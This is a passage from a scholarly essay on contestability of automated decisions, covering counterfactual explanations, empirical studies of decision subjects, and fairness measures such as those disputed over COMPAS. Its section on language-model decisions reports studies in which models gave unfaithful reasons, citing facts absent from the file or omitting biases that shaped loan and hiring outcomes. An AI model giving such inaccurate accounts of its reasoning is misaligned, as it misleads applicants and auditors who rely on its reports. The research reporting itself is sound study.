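Huang and Grote require less of an explanation. Under their narrow definition of contestability, the information a person receives must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. They assume that the decision is fully automated and consider three ways it could go wrong.

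The first is discrimination, and their main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant who scored "red" on a personality test. He needed to know that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. Without this counterfactual, he could hardly claim that he lost the job because of the test. He also had to show that he did badly because of his bipolar disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point. The same counterfactual would be much less useful to an applicant without such reports.

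Behm's case also shows why one explanation will rarely serve for both recourse and challenge. An explanation for recourse has to name features that people can change, such as work experience, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features that they can't easily change, such as race, sex, age or disability. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate called Kenji who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the statement about race, because nobody has an uncontroversial way to measure which change is smaller.

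To rule out discrimination, he would also need to check combinations of features. A model might refuse a woman who isn't white, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. If each forbidden feature has just one alternative, *n* features produce 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Producing one counterfactual takes little work, but the work needed for a complete set grows exponentially with the number of features.

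Such checks also work only if the model receives the feature in question. If a lender leaves race out of its data, changing the applicant's race has no effect on the decision, even if the model relies on a postcode that largely reveals it. Huang and Grote mention this problem but do not try to solve it.

The second failure is that a pattern may hold for most people but not for this one. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets are often low in iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The explanation helps him argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong, but only if he knows about vegan diets, anaemia and his own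 condition, and receives this counterfactual rather than one about his sleep. His argument depends mainly on his diagnosis, which Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence.

The third failure is an error in the data or the calculation. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the explanation included the ratio she needed, she could work out that she already meets it and spot the error. Since such errors are more or less random, nobody can guarantee that the explanation will include the right number. Huang and Grote recommend a simpler remedy: show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. For our applicant with the mistaken missed payment, that would work better than any of the three explanation methods.

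The two papers differ partly because they apply different standards of proof. An oddity near the applicant's case may be enough to prompt a review but far too little to change the decision, so it is useful only if someone will carry out that review.

### Who chooses the explanation

Since several counterfactuals are true at once, an institution can mislead people without saying anything false. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this *explanation hacking*, and Huang and Grote treat it as a serious problem for contestability. A lender that told our applicant only about the income of $34,000 would be telling the truth while steering her away from the one item on her file that she could dispute. Kenji's employer could do the same by mentioning only his experience.

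Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that people should get the explanation that best helps them understand why a decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that such an explanation can still leave out something important. Race may be a minor factor in rejecting a job applicant, but if an applicant of another race with the same record would have got the job, the rejected applicant has grounds for complaint whatever the main reason was.

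They propose letting people ask the questions. A decision subject could query the model several times and choose what to change each time, so Behm could test both his personality score and his race. The institution would no longer choose the explanation, and people could draw on facts that only they know. Freiesleben and colleagues think European data protection law arguably already entitles people to what-if access, which is much the same.

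The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A person therefore needs to know what to ask, and Behm may not have realized that his disorder was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her daily habits but not which of them matter. They suggest publishing summaries of the features a model relies on most and providing caseworkers who know the system and have seen similar cases. They admit that counterfactual explanations would then take considerably more resources than their reputation suggests.

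### Are post hoc explanations insincere?

Explanation hacking requires someone to choose the true explanation that suits them. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that methods such as LIME, which it calls "insincere-by-design", mislead people even when everyone involved is honest. These methods explain a second, simpler model, so the reasons they give may not be the reasons for the decision.

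They compare LIME to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the clerk looks through that morning's cases for a pattern. Everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison and this prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt and this prisoner had not, the shirts would have fitted the data equally well. A prisoner who believes the clerk may spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference.

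Their other example is an imaginary law school that predicts performance from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the admission test. A neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants, and a simple linear model makes 9. Suppose the school uses the network and explains it with a straight line that fits well in the middle of the range. According to the line, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough for an applicant with an LSAT score of 175, but the network requires 3.4.

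In practice, LIME would fit a new line for that applicant. Babic and Cohen see this as a further problem, because different applicants then receive explanations that contradict each other. I think the explanations would contradict each other only if each were meant to describe the whole model, since a curved boundary has different slopes in different places.

The clerk is also an imperfect comparison. The clerk only looks at past decisions, whereas LIME changes the inputs and records how the model's output changes. If shirt colour had no effect on the model, LIME would normally give it a weight near zero. The objection is weaker still against counterfactuals, which are true statements about the model itself and involve no second model. The objection is still right that a LIME explanation is an approximation, and that an applicant has no way to tell how good it is in her case.

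Gillian Hadfield objects on different grounds, arguing that a bank which refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate reason, but not necessarily the one that actually produced the refusal. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. That reason may be acceptable in each case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants, so anyone who accepts it at face value will miss the discrimination. Babic and Cohen grant that people often can't know their own motives, so the law can't demand sincerity from judges. They think it can demand more of software, because developers can build models that reveal exactly how they reach a result.

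Such models are called *interpretable*. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. The toy lender's formula and a short list of if-then rules are both examples. With the formula, an applicant doesn't need LIME, and the lender can't hide the missed payment by choosing which counterfactual to report. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models but would not require them everywhere, since some would be less accurate, and a rule with 10,000 inputs would not help anyone plan. They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

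An interpretable model removes doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right. Our applicant can reproduce every step from her file to the model's estimate of 0.78 and still not know whether 78 or 83 in 100 people like her repay. To find out, someone has to compare the model's estimates with whether borrowers actually repaid.

### Reasons written by language models

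A lender or employer can also have a language model make the decision and write the reasons for it. The written reasons may not match what produced the decision, but people can easily assume they do because the text reads like a letter from a person. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. An *unsound* explanation cites factors that did not influence the decision, and an *incomplete* one omits factors that did.

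Mortgage refusals provide a clear example of unsound reasons. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other replaced it with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. The applicant's finances were identical in both. The models had to approve or refuse each application and pick reasons for a refusal from a standard list of nine.

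The prompts contained no information about credit history, yet a model adapted for finance often cited it. Among applications from majority-Black areas of Georgia that this model refused in both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6 percent of the originals and 45.9 percent of the versions altered to show a white neighbourhood. Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic areas in New York, it chose "Other" in 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the altered versions. An applicant given "Other" as the reason has no specific claim to dispute, such as one about her income. Instructions to avoid bias made these differences in reasons more common.

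These figures may overstate the problem in real lending. The prompts lacked credit scores and other facts that underwriters normally use, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood data. Agarwal and colleagues also did not use the models' own prompt format or test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use.

False claims about the file also occur in other tasks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose among possible answers to quiz questions and identify what was missing from one they rejected. When the models named a specific missing fact, it was actually there about 32 percent of the time. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it. In one set of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seems to have had some influence.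 The effect did not reappear reliably with other models or with more options. The "candidates" were mostly things like films, so the results are only indirect evidence about job applicants.

Incomplete reasons are harder to catch. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one attribute of an application at a time, then checked whether the decisions shifted and whether the models' written reasoning cited that attribute. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the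 other.

Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, by around 3 to 5 percentage points, without citing gender, and both versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and they acknowledge that some of their edits may have changed more than the intended attribute. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested. An earlier study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), also found that clues such as the college a candidate attended could bias decisions without any sign of this in the written reasoning.

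An applicant can catch some unsound reasons by comparing the letter with her file. If the letter mentions a credit history that the lender never had, she can show that the reason is baseless, although the refusal might still be correct on other grounds. But this comparison can't reveal a factor that the letter left out. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, compares stated reasons with the résumé and makes clear that a match doesn't establish how the model reached its result. Finding an omitted factor takes paired applications, usually many, because a single changed decision could be a quirk of wording. The loan result for religion came from 2,500 applications. A regulator or an outside auditor could run a test that large, but a refused borrower with a handful of queries could not.

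## What do people affected by these decisions say they need?

Whether people often need something other than an explanation is partly a factual question, and researchers have begun to investigate it. Their studies measure what people ask for, what makes them feel fairly treated, and what gets a wrong decision reversed. These are easy to confuse but can differ. A loan applicant might ask for an explanation, feel better treated because the lender let her appeal, and win the appeal because a lawyer wrote it.

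### What people ask for

In a preliminary study for *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a fictional home loan refusal and asked what they would want to contest. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI.

An objection to a factor or its weight is an objection to the lender's rule, so nearly half of these people wanted to challenge something that correcting a file would not fix. This is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem, because the factors in this scenario included gender, which many people would immediately object to. When the researchers removed gender and marital status for their main experiment, participants generally thought the remaining factors fair and relevant. How often people question a rule seems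 to depend on which factors it uses. It also depends on whether they can see the rule, and the 58 had just read explanations that discussed the factors.

The researchers recruited 267 participants online for the main experiment. Each read about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan application, and saw the ten facts the bank had asked for, such as income, credit score and number of dependants. About half also received an explanation that gave the weight of each fact and described changes that would have led to approval. The researchers then asked participants what information they would have liked and what would have made the process fairer.

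Of the 133 people who got no explanation, 115 said the bank should explain in detail how it used the facts and why it refused the loan. Thirty-four wanted the bank to tell Kim what else to do. Of the 134 who got an explanation, 70 praised its level of detail and 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system. Twenty-three worried that more information would make the explanation harder to understand.

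The figure of 115 comes from asking people what information was missing, a question that invites requests for an explanation. It shows that people notice when an explanation is absent, but not that they would choose one over a second look at the application. When participants could name anything that would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone at the bank. Only 17 said the bank should take individual circumstances into account, which is the complaint of the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital.

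In a later Delft study, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with more at stake, who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The interviews were about a model that Amsterdam had designed to score reports of illegal holiday rentals, so that inspectors would know which to investigate first. The city had not put it into use by January 2024. Each participant read a mock letter from their own city that accused them of renting illegally and mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and then a sheet describing the system.

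All 21 people wanted to know first why the system had flagged them. Until they knew that, they couldn't tell whether they had broken a rule or the city had made a mistake. The sheet listed features with numbers, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for an anonymous report, but this explanation did not satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. They wanted evidence of a violation and a clear reason for the penalty, which is closer to a justification than to an account of how the model works. Many also wanted to read the policy behind the decision to check that the system followed it.

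Participants imagined that they had broken the rules, had rented with a licence, or had never rented out their home. Some began to question the system beyond its result, but only in the last case, because it is hard to prove that you did not rent out your home. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, since they didn't see what they could do with the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to dispute the weights and how the city had developed the system.

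The interviews still give the critics some support. Even participants with little knowledge of AI wanted to be able to question whether the city could lawfully use it and whether the policy behind the decision was appropriate. Technical knowledge affected participants' interest in the model much more than their interest in the rule. However, every participant had a university degree, and none had received such a letter from this system. A few admitted that they would never have read the information sheet outside an interview, and some became concerned about the system only after reading it.

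*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) studied how users appeal content moderation, in which a platform removes posts or suspends accounts that break its rules. Users' appeals objected to the decision itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, the idea of automating it and the inconsistency of the system. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports on later design workshops with communities that had had trouble with moderation, where participants' proposals centred on representation, better communication and compassion.

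Organisations ask for more than individuals do. Australia's proposed AI ethics framework said that people should be able to challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Many of the 65 respondents in *Conceptualising Contestability* wanted people to be able to challenge its design, training data, decision rules and effects on whole groups as well. Several suggested class actions, because an AI system is more likely to affect people as members of a group than as individuals.

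Most of these responses came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions think people need than of what refused applicants want. That includes the respondents' view that explanation is a necessary step towards contesting a decision. The researchers also chose the 65 from 116 published responses for their use of words such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress", so the sample can't show how widely people care about contestability.

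### What makes people feel fairly treated

The experiment about Kim's loan mainly tested perceived fairness. Besides the explanation, the researchers varied whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. They also told some participants that Kim had no right to appeal, others that Kim could object and submit new information, and others that Kim could ask a different person to make a new decision.

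Participants rated two kinds of fairness on a scale from −3 to 3. *Informational fairness* concerned what the bank told Kim, such as whether the information was thorough and understandable. *Procedural fairness* concerned the process, including whether Kim had a voice, whether the bank treated everyone consistently and whether it could correct mistakes.

Explanations raised informational fairness and appeals raised procedural fairness, both by a large amount. The human check had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the two kinds of appeal were about equally effective. Explanations did not increase the effect of the right to appeal.

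These results partly follow from the questions. People who read an explanation will naturally say that the bank gave more thorough information. Likewise, appeals had by far their largest effect on the item about correcting mistakes, which Yurrita and colleagues call unsurprising. Other items are more revealing:

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Fresh decision by another person |
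|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Every figure is below zero. An appeal made the process seem less bad, but participants still thought Kim had little voice and even less influence.

When the researchers used procedural and informational fairness together to predict how fair people found the process overall, procedural fairness was the stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.87 against 0.27). This favours the critics, who put the process first, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting. The researchers did not plan a test of the more direct comparison, between overall fairness with and without an appeal.

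In a large online experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeals made users see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Participants in the loan study read about someone else's right to appeal, a design the researchers chose because people tend to rate a process as fairer when they like its result. In the moderation study, people wrote appeals against unfavourable decisions, and someone who has just lost may think less of an appeal than someone reading about one. The loan study also measured whether mistakes could be corrected, which a right to appeal improves almost by definition. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that adding an option to appeal will make people who are refused feel fairly treated.

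Who decides may matter more than some technical details. In another experiment, with 223 people, Yurrita (2025) varied the profile of the human decision maker, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the decision maker's profile affected how capable participants thought that person was. This is compatible with the loan study, which found no significant effect from human checks in which an employee stepped in only if the system was unsure. Many participants in that study asked for more human involvement even when the bank already had an employee checking.

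None of these ratings show whether a decision was fair. Yurrita and colleagues warn that an institution could use explanations to make a system seem fairer than it is. For example, a lender's explanation might reassure an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. She would see the decision as fairer but be worse off, because she would be less likely to complain.

An explanation given to the decision maker can also affect the decision before its subject hears of it, so the subject might benefit without ever reading the explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI system's help, and with added information about bias. It reports that giving these explanations to the people deciding made their decisions fairer, but the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number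 generator.

### What gets a wrong decision reversed

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what overturns a refusal, which experiments about perceptions can't show. The researchers studied people seeking land or housing from the state. Near Chennai in India, they spoke to 20 applicants from Irula communities, an Indigenous group with a long history of displacement, and to officials and staff of a local charity. In the Boston area, they interviewed six people who had used or applied for housing assistance, along with case managers, lawyers and housing officials. No algorithm made these decisions, but the researchers wanted to understand, before more public agencies automate, how people challenge them.

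One woman in the Boston area appealed after the housing authority refused her priority status, and she won. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand why it had refused her.

Her case suggests that a person can contest a decision she doesn't understand if someone helping her understands it. Her case manager understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. This supports Vredenburgh's proposal to provide experts and advocates alongside a general description of the rules. It also suggests testing explanations differently, by whether an adviser can use them. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with an interface that helps social counsellors understand and contest the results of a welfare fraud detection system.

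Advisers also know which arguments an agency will accept. One lawyer described tenants who go to a hearing about losing their housing, apologise and promise that it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead show that a tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor would reassess her medication. Both responses admit the problem, but the lawyer's gives the authority evidence it can act on. Another tenant might have a right to adjustments for a disability but never use the legal term that prompts officials to consider it. One case manager noticed that staff were demanding documents that state regulations did not require. A client who was told, accurately, that they had been refused because those documents were missing would probably have gone looking for them.

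Often people could not get anyone to consider their case. Officials in India asked for bribes or said they had never received an application, so the charity's coordinators kept dated copies and had officials sign them at every visit. In the Boston area, an applicant could lose her place on the waiting list by missing a letter. After following up for about a decade, one woman learned that her name was no longer on the list and that she would have to reapply. She needed her place back, and an explanation of how the authority ranks applicants would not have restored it.

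Social media users face similar problems. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against moderation decisions. Many had found no instructions for appealing or had received no reply. The Next Web (2026) reported that hackers had seized an influencer's accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a good argument achieves little if nobody with authority reads it.

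The clearest challenge to a rule in these studies also succeeded through pressure. A district official in India had repeatedly refused widows' benefit cards to women who had no death certificate for their husbands. One woman could not get a certificate because her husband had disappeared. She and others in her position went to the official's office together, the press reported it, and he issued the cards at once. The women already knew why he had refused them, but they thought the requirement was wrong in cases like theirs and lacked the power to make him listen. Karusala and colleagues leave open whether such exceptions become policy.

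The interviews can't show how often help leads to success. The researchers found many applicants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so people who had nobody to help them are probably missing. Automation could also make helpers less effective. A case manager can phone a housing officer and ask what went wrong, but that officer may be unable to say why a model gave a low score.

The same interviews suggest that what people ask for may not show what they need. The woman who won her appeal might have asked for nothing in a survey. She said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was an immigrant, was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

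### How far the evidence supports the critics

Both Delft studies found strong demand for explanations, and participants in the rental interviews wanted the reason for the decision before anything else. This evidence counts against the critics if they mean that people don't want explanations. The critics are right, however, about the kind of explanation that computer scientists usually supply. A list of feature weights did not give participants the evidence they wanted, and people who understood the reason for a refusal well still needed help, access or pressure to overturn it.

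Support for the claim about values is more mixed. People usually start with their own case, and question the system if a factor looks objectionable or if they believe they were wrongly accused. But few individuals are in a position to challenge the system alone. One participant in the rental study said that if he were the only person in his social circle to get the letter, he wouldn't immediately try to discredit the AI, but that if several of them got it, they might form a group to do so. Others thought that a group could compare cases and find repeated errors. If few people complain about a system's values, it may therefore be because they see no practical way to pursue a complaint alone.

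Participants also did not want the job of correcting the system. They thought it unfair that someone it had wrongly flagged should have to prove her innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time. One said that city employees should contest the AI's result before sending the letter. A right to challenge values would not satisfy these people if it left all the work to them.

No participant in these studies had been turned down by a real system and then offered a choice between an explanation, a fresh review and a say in the rule. The evidence can therefore show that people want more than an explanation, but not which alternative they would give up an explanation to get.

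## Where do values enter an automated decision system?

People have to find a system's values before they can challenge them. At six main points, the people who commission and build a system judge what matters, often without noticing.

| Point | What someone has to judge | The toy lender's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Profitable lending |
| Target variable | What to predict | Whether a borrower repaid |
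| Data and categories | Which records to use and how to sort them | Past loans, with all missed payments counted alike |
| Features | Which facts may affect the score | Income and missed payments |
| Threshold | How bad each kind of mistake is | 0.80 |
| Fairness | Which differences between groups are acceptable | None stated |

### Purpose and target

How a score affects people depends on the purpose it is used for. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that American courts use predictions of reoffending for different purposes. Some states let judges consider them in sentencing, so a mistaken high score can lead to a longer sentence. The federal courts use a similar score to reduce the risk that people under supervision will reoffend, so the same mistake may lead to someone getting help she didn't need.

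Most purposes are too vague for software to work with directly, so developers need a target that stands in for them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this with two terms from the social sciences. The unobservable thing, such as health need, is a *construct*, and its measurable stand-in is an *operationalization*. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer that measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Women and minorities whom earlier employers underpaid would then count as worse employees.

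*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case from American health systems, which run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

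The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and poorer treatment by the health system. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

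The software did not use race as a feature, so removing race could not have fixed the problem, but changing the target could have. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. In the highest-risk group, 14.1 percent of patients were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target.

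Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, and the new target reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. Finding a better target need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, reports that a diagnostic tool could compare the same three targets using records from 1,024 patients.

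This case, which critics of automated decisions often cite, is unusually easy. The stated aim was to find patients with complex health needs, and cost turned out to be a poor stand-in for need. The manufacturer could accept that without giving up its aim. As Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, the program was also partly meant to save money, which made cost a reasonable thing to predict. Someone who thinks a hospital should not ration nursing care to save money disagrees with that purpose, and more health data won't resolve the disagreement. Even the improved target gives some weight to cost, and patients' records can't determine how much weight it should have.

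An explanation of one score would not have exposed the problem. The hospital could have truthfully told a Black patient that her predicted costs were too low for the program, but she would have had no way to know that white patients who were no sicker had higher predicted costs. The researchers found the problem because they had everyone's scores, the prediction target and separate records of how ill people were.

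### Data, categories and features

Even the definition of a month can determine who gets money. Jacobs and Wallach describe Universal Credit, a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month period, which started on the date of her claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get a smaller benefit. The Australian system that spread yearly income evenly across the year had a similar flaw. The designers treated regular paydays as normal and, probably without intending to, penalized people with irregular ones. They could easily have found the problem by starting the month on a different day and checking whether a claimant's calculated income changed.

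Choosing categories also requires judgement. Jacobs mentions systems that record gender as one of two options and refuse an account to anyone who selects neither. Auditors have to choose categories too. Obermeyer and colleagues classified all patients who identified as Black as Black, even if they also reported other identities, and accepted that this kept them from studying people with several racial or ethnic identities.

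Choosing features involves deciding which facts may count against a person. A feature can improve a model's predictions for a bad reason. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted strokes. These are signs that someone uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

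Adding features to a model can do more harm when its target is a poor stand-in for what we want to predict. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one of them more heavily. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will improve its predictions of who gets arrested and worsen its predictions of who commits a crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine how the choice of features affects which patients a program selects when cost stands in for need.

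Leaving a fact out is also a choice, like the toy lender's decision not to ask why people missed payments.

### The threshold

The toy lender approves people whose chance of repaying is at least 0.80. Suppose a repaid loan earns it 10 and a default costs it 40. If *p* is the chance that an applicant will repay, approving her is worth on average

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*)

and refusing her is worth nothing. Approval pays when 10*p* is at least 40(1 − *p*), which means

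*p* ≥ 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80

This calculation includes only the lender's gains and losses. An applicant who would have repaid also loses something when the lender refuses her, such as the car she needed to get to work. Count that as a harm of 6. Refusing her now has an average cost of 6*p*, and approval is the better choice when

*p* ≥ 40 / (40 + 10 + 6) ≈ 0.71

The applicant with a score of 0.78 now gets her loan, although nothing about her or the model has changed. The lender loses 1 on average by approving people like her, while refusing them causes an average harm of 4.68.

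Taking borrowers' interests into account can also raise the threshold. A default can ruin a borrower's credit for years. If that counts as a further harm of 20, the total harm from a default is 60, the threshold rises to 60 / (60 + 10 + 6) ≈ 0.79, and the lender refuses her again. Repayment data can't show whether 6 and 20 are the right figures. The original threshold of 0.80 also depended on a choice about these harms, because it set both at zero.

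Philosophers of science call this problem *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that since evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, based on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient.

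In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Heather Douglas (2000) used studies of the pollutant dioxin to extend the argument to earlier stages of research. Researchers can also make harmful mistakes when they choose a method or classify their data, so Douglas holds that values have a proper role there too. In a later passage, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), Douglas contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with the justice system, which tolerates some false negatives to avoid false positives. A lender with a threshold of 0.80 resembles the justice system, except that the lender is mainly protecting itself.

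### Two measures of fairness

A system can also make different mistakes about different groups. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. COMPAS scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, treating every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

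Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this. Among defendants with higher scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. ProPublica was looking at *error rates*, the share of people who got the wrong label among those who did, or did not, reoffend. Northpointe was looking at *predictive parity*, which requires a high-risk label to be right equally often for each group. Chouldechova showed that the two conflict when groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who reoffend. The quantities are tied together by this equation:

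false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *b*, their false positive rates must differ. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
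| People who reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 30 | 24 |
| Others labelled high risk | 20 | 16 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Others wrongly labelled high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

To raise Group B's false positive rate to 40 percent, the tool would have to label eight more people who won't reoffend as high-risk. Only 24 of the 48 high-risk labels in Group B, or 50 percent, would then be right, so a high-risk label would be less likely to be right in Group B than in Group A. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

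In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves. One of their conditions is *calibration*, which requires scores to match actual reoffending rates in each group, so that about 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 reoffend. The others require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. Any method, whether software or a panel of judges, can meet all these conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

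Some compromise is possible. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that developers can sometimes construct calibrated scores that lead to labels with equal error rates, including for COMPAS. This is possible because calibration applies to the scores, not the labels. But by Chouldechova's equation, if the base rates differ, the high-risk label will still be right more often for one group than for the other.

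Someone therefore has to choose between equal error rates and predictive parity. Equal error rates matter to a defendant who won't reoffend and doesn't want her race to raise her risk of a wrong label, while predictive parity matters to a judge who needs a label to mean the same thing for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If 50 people who are obviously low risk joined Group A, its rate would fall from 20 of 50 to 20 of 100, but the 20 people with wrong labels would be no better off.

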